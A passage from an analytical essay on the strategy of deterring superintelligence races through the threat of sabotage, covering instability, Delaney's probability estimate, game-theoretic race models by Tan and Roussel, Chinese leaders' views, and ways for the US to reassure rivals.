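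They could have gone further, because prevention has one real advantage over retaliation. A president whose country has just been destroyed gains nothing by destroying the enemy's, which is why strategists worried so much about whether anyone would give the order. A saboteur still has a future to protect and can improve it by acting. But it also has everything to lose, since sabotaging a rival may bring on the destruction that a state retaliating after a nuclear strike has already suffered.

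A state can also deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, which would make their threat of sabotage hard to believe. They describe a strategy based on this, in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation, hardens its projects and makes them difficult to understand from outside. They call the strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff without agreed red lines.

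A threat of covert sabotage is more believable than a threat of missile strikes because the saboteur may escape retaliation. Karl Mueller argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, published with RAND) that a large missile strike would have an obvious author, but a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination might not, and that a threat of punishment is weak against an unidentified attacker. The drawback for the saboteur is that the victim may blame the wrong country, or not know whose demands it would have to meet to make the attacks stop.

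Attitudes will also have to change before the threat is believable. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments see training an AI model as normal business and bombing a datacentre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms follow strategic reality, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is true, but nuclear norms developed over many years, after the world had seen what the bomb did to two cities. Governments might see no such demonstration of superintelligence until it is too late to respond.

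### Hair-trigger instability

In the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr worry less that the threat would be empty than that someone might carry it out by mistake. They expect each side to study the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity, because the moment of danger will be so hard to recognise. The result, in a passage that Mazarr quotes, "could be a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

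The deadline for sabotage creates instability, because a state that relies on sabotage may lose its only chance if it waits to learn whether a warning is false. If a rival also seems about to attack the state's datacentres, the state has a further reason to act first. This can happen even if neither government wants a conflict, as long as each suspects that the other is close to deciding to attack.

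Hendrycks and Khoja usually answer that the race would frighten governments with or without MAIM. This doesn't fully meet the charge, because under MAIM, governments would prepare to attack as a matter of policy. Military staffs would write plans, hackers would plant software in foreign datacentres for later use, and officials would build careers on warning of threats in time. A frightened government without those preparations would be slower to attack, and might discover its mistake in the meantime.

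Analysts also disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that the main risk lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states know little about each other's abilities. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would end this uncertainty sooner. Miles Brundage sees speed itself as the danger, since competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. He also warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

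Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as speed. If the race were fast but the leading companies kept their best models secret, rivals would face a short deadline with poor information, and they would have the least time to check their fears when those fears were greatest.

Fearon doubts that such a strike against nuclear forces will ever be possible. In his chapter for the volume, he argues that a country with a well-prepared arsenal could defeat even an AGI-assisted first strike by using decoys, moving its weapons unpredictably, isolating its control systems and finding other ways to deliver its warheads. If he is right, the shift in power that would lead to preventive war under his theory would be much smaller than leaders fear. Kreps and colleagues contrast this with Mueller's point that leaders act on what they believe. A government could start a preventive war over a first-strike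 capability that its rival would never have had.

### Delaney's one-in-four estimate

Delaney is one of the few writers to put a number on whether MAIM would work. He breaks the argument into three premises, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur:

1. China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
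2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying them gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 per cent. The same figures also give the probabilities of the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
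| China doesn't expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it but doesn't cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States doesn't back down | 17% |

On these estimates, two in every five successful sabotage campaigns would leave the superpowers in an unresolved confrontation. Anyone encouraged by a 25 per cent chance of success has to weigh it against a 17 per cent chance of such a confrontation.

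Delaney calls the premises "largely independent", but their probabilities can be multiplied even if they aren't, because he states the second premise on the condition that the first is true, and the third on the condition that both are. Independence would matter only if he had estimated each premise without assuming the others.

It is easy to confuse the overall chance that the United States would back down if attacked with the chance that it would back down given that China has chosen to attack, and here the two differ. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so an attack is some evidence that China judged the Americans likely to yield. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the American government is cautious and would back down 90 per cent of the time, and a 40 per cent chance that it is stubborn and would back down 15 per cent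 of the time. China can partly tell which it is facing, so it attacks a cautious government with probability 80 per cent and a stubborn one with probability 30 per cent.

Overall, China still attacks 60 per cent of the time, and a government picked at random would still back down 60 per cent of the time. But because China mostly attacks cautious governments, 75 per cent of its attacks lead to a retreat. This raises the final figure from 25 to about 32 per cent.

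The link could also run the other way, because an attack severe enough to cause a six-month delay might make Americans angrier and less willing to compromise. If the two 60 per cent figures were estimated separately, the final answer could be anywhere from 14 to 42 per cent, depending on how China's decision to attack and America's decision to yield were correlated.

A larger problem is that the second premise requires an attack. If the threat alone persuaded the United States not to race, China would have nothing to attack, and the premise would be false by Delaney's definition, even though this is the outcome that supporters of sabotage deterrence most want. Delaney acknowledges that a government which expected to be sabotaged and then to back down might do best not to race, or at least not visibly. The 25 per cent therefore mostly measures whether sabotage would succeed after deterrence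 had failed. The chance of peaceful deterrence would be added to that figure, though a state that only stopped racing visibly would still be racing in secret.

Delaney's reasons for his figures are more informative than their product. In favour of the second premise, he cites China's distrust of American promises, since the United States has sometimes overthrown governments that challenged its interests. Against it, he cites the fear of escalation and the strangeness of attacking another country's civilian industry. He adds that further attacks on American datacentres would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. On the third premise, he expects American voters to care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about gaining dominance, and thinks China might agree to limit its own AI in return.

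He also doubts that Washington would take the threat seriously at first, because China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not follow through on. China could show it was serious by starting with small attacks and escalating, but that would take time, and a fast recursion might leave very little.

### Two models of the race

Mathematical models of the AI race give different answers about whether fear of catastrophe would restrain it. In RAND's simplest model, from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. If being first is worth more than the extra risk, both tend to accelerate. If the risk outweighs the benefit of being first, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to go slowly becomes more stable.

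Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this stops being true once the race has begun. Two rivals choose when to deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes nearly everything. Deployment may also cause a catastrophe that hits both of them equally, whoever was responsible. Suppose the prize is worth *V*, deployment costs *I*, and there is a probability *r* of a catastrophe that costs each side *D*. In a simplified version of the model:

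- a state that deploys first expects (1 − *r*) × *V* − *r* × *D* − *I*
- a state that lets its rival deploy first expects −*r* × *D*.

The advantage of going first is the difference between them, (1 − *r*) × *V* − *I*, which doesn't depend on how bad the catastrophe would be. A state that is sure its rival will deploy can't avoid the risk by waiting, so it might as well try to win. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which states deploy even though they expect to end up worse off, and finds that this region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. He expects smaller disasters along the way to make no difference, because they don't reduce the prize for winning.

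The model has no move that corresponds to MAIM, since neither player can stop the other. Adding one changes the result. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, and a state can pay 20 to sabotage its rival and then refrain from deploying AGI itself:

| Choice | Catastrophe costs each side 500 | Catastrophe costs each side 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −30 | −130 |
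| Let the rival deploy first | −100 | −200 |
| Sabotage that always works | −20 | −20 |
| Sabotage that works half the time | −70 | −120 |

Reliable sabotage is the best choice in both columns. If sabotage works only half the time, racing is better in the first column and sabotage is better in the second. Once a state can prevent the catastrophe, sabotage becomes more attractive the worse the catastrophe would be. MAIM's defenders could use this argument, but it depends on sabotage being effective and the attacker's expected loss being small. If an attack also carried a serious risk of nuclear war, that loss would be far above 20 and racing would again be the better choice.

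Tan proposes making developers liable for the damage and sharing the prize. In the simplified version, going first stops being worthwhile once the winner must give up about 44 per cent of the prize. He thinks verification would slow the race while states were developing AGI but make the final stage less stable, because each side would fear a sudden breakout.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful. In their model, two states choose whether to race or pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states *C*.

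Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything, and a state that races always beats one that pauses. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely and expects 0.5. A state that breaks the pause expects 0.85 − 0.15 × *C*, where *C* is how bad losing control of AI would be relative to how good winning safely would be. It therefore keeps to the pause if *C* is above about 2.3. If the loser still got 0.3, the threshold would fall to about 1.3.

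If the rival is already racing, *C* affects both choices equally in this example and drops out, as it does in Tan's model. The two models therefore differ less than they appear to. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy, while Roussel and colleagues allow for the chance that it won't.

| | Tan | Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Two rivals in a race already under way | Two states, one of which may be ahead |
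| Choice | When to deploy | Whether to race or pause |
| Winner's advantage | Close to everything | Anything from nothing to everything |
| Visibility | Each side can respond to the other's moves | States know the gap but not how much ability superintelligence requires |
| Result | The fear of catastrophe doesn't slow the race | A pause can be stable if losing control would be costly enough |

The full model of Roussel and colleagues produces four situations. When the cost of losing control is very high, both states pause whatever the other does. When it is low, both race. In between, both may prefer to pause but need to trust each other, or the leader may pause while the follower tries to overtake it. Racing is most likely when the states are nearly level, because a small effort could then decide the winner. A small lead is therefore a reason for concern, although writers on MAIM mostly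 treat it as reassuring.

They also cite earlier work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that knowing more about a rival's progress can increase the danger by tempting competitors to neglect safety. MAIM requires rivals to see each other's projects clearly enough to attack them. A follower would learn from the same information that it was just close enough to win by neglecting safety. Neither model includes a state that watches its rival and can stop it in time, so neither can show which effect would be stronger.

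### What Chinese leaders appear to believe

China is the country most likely to carry out the threat against an American project, so MAIM depends heavily on whether China's leaders think superintelligence would be decisive. The public evidence suggests that for most of 2026 they did not.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, finds that China wasn't obviously talking or behaving as if it was trying to reach superintelligence first. They also saw neither the secrecy nor the strict controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people connected with the United States have constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance. Mazarr's summary of Chinese expert opinion supports the same conclusion.

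If states were indifferent to a rival's AI research, war would be less likely and deterrence would be weaker. Rendall and his co-authors expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do the same to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was evidently going through an intelligence explosion.

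If Chinese leaders came to fear losing control of AI more than American dominance, MAIM could be easier to maintain, because that fear doesn't depend on the size of the lead. They would also have a reason to restrain their own companies and to prefer an agreement to an attack. Public statements would be a poor guide to any plans for sabotage, because a government planning to sabotage American projects secretly would have no reason to announce it, although one that wanted to deter those projects would.

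Chinese analysts may also see American companies as closer to the US government than they are. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao on how the Chinese military reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. Military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If that habit persists, Beijing might see a recursion that a company began for commercial reasons as an American bid for dominance, even if the White House was barely aware of it.

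### Reassuring a rival

A leader could make an attack less likely by persuading its rivals that it would not use superintelligence to destroy them. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss this, arguing that states can't trust such assurances. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a leader could build trust deliberately, and examine how the United States might try.

They identify two obstacles. First, a promise that suits the United States today may not suit it once AI has made it far more powerful, which is Powell's problem applied to AI. Second, American intentions may change, either because different people take office or because the same people are more tempted by dominance once it is within reach.

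Most of the usual ways to make a promise believable fail for one of these reasons. A president could stake the country's reputation on a public pledge, but voters might not punish a broken promise to an adversary, and a dominant United States would have less need of other countries' goodwill. Spending money to show good intentions doesn't work either, because an aggressive government would spend just as much. It has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is ready.

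Patell and Guest see more promise in having a state put up something it gets back only if it keeps its word. For example, the United States could place valuable assets in escrow and forfeit them if it attacked another country's sovereignty. To deter a government that wanted world domination, the assets would have to be worth more to it than domination. They also consider making domination impossible by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Rivals would then have to verify that every powerful American system had this restriction, that no hidden system lacked it, and that the systems would pass it on to their successors. Developers can't yet make models refuse requests reliably, let alone prove to a foreign government that they have done so.

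Reassuring rivals is easier if they are already uncertain whether they will be dominated. The United States could dominate China only if decisive dominance is possible, the United States achieves it, and it then chooses to use it. If Chinese leaders gave each step an even chance, assuming the ones before it, the total would be 12.5 per cent. Suppose they would risk an attack at anything above 10 per cent. Reassurance that lowered the chance of the last step to 25 per cent would bring the total down to about 6 per cent, even though Chinese leaders would still be far from sure of American intentions. The reassurance might also need to last only a few years if China expected to catch up.

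Mazarr recommends a mutual promise not to attack AI projects. This would be a simpler first step, though he admits there is too little trust for such promises to be enough on their own. Burdette and Demelash's finding suggests that the American promise would be harder to keep. If the United States had a monopoly on AGI, it would have to let China build its own just when the United States had the strongest reason to interfere.
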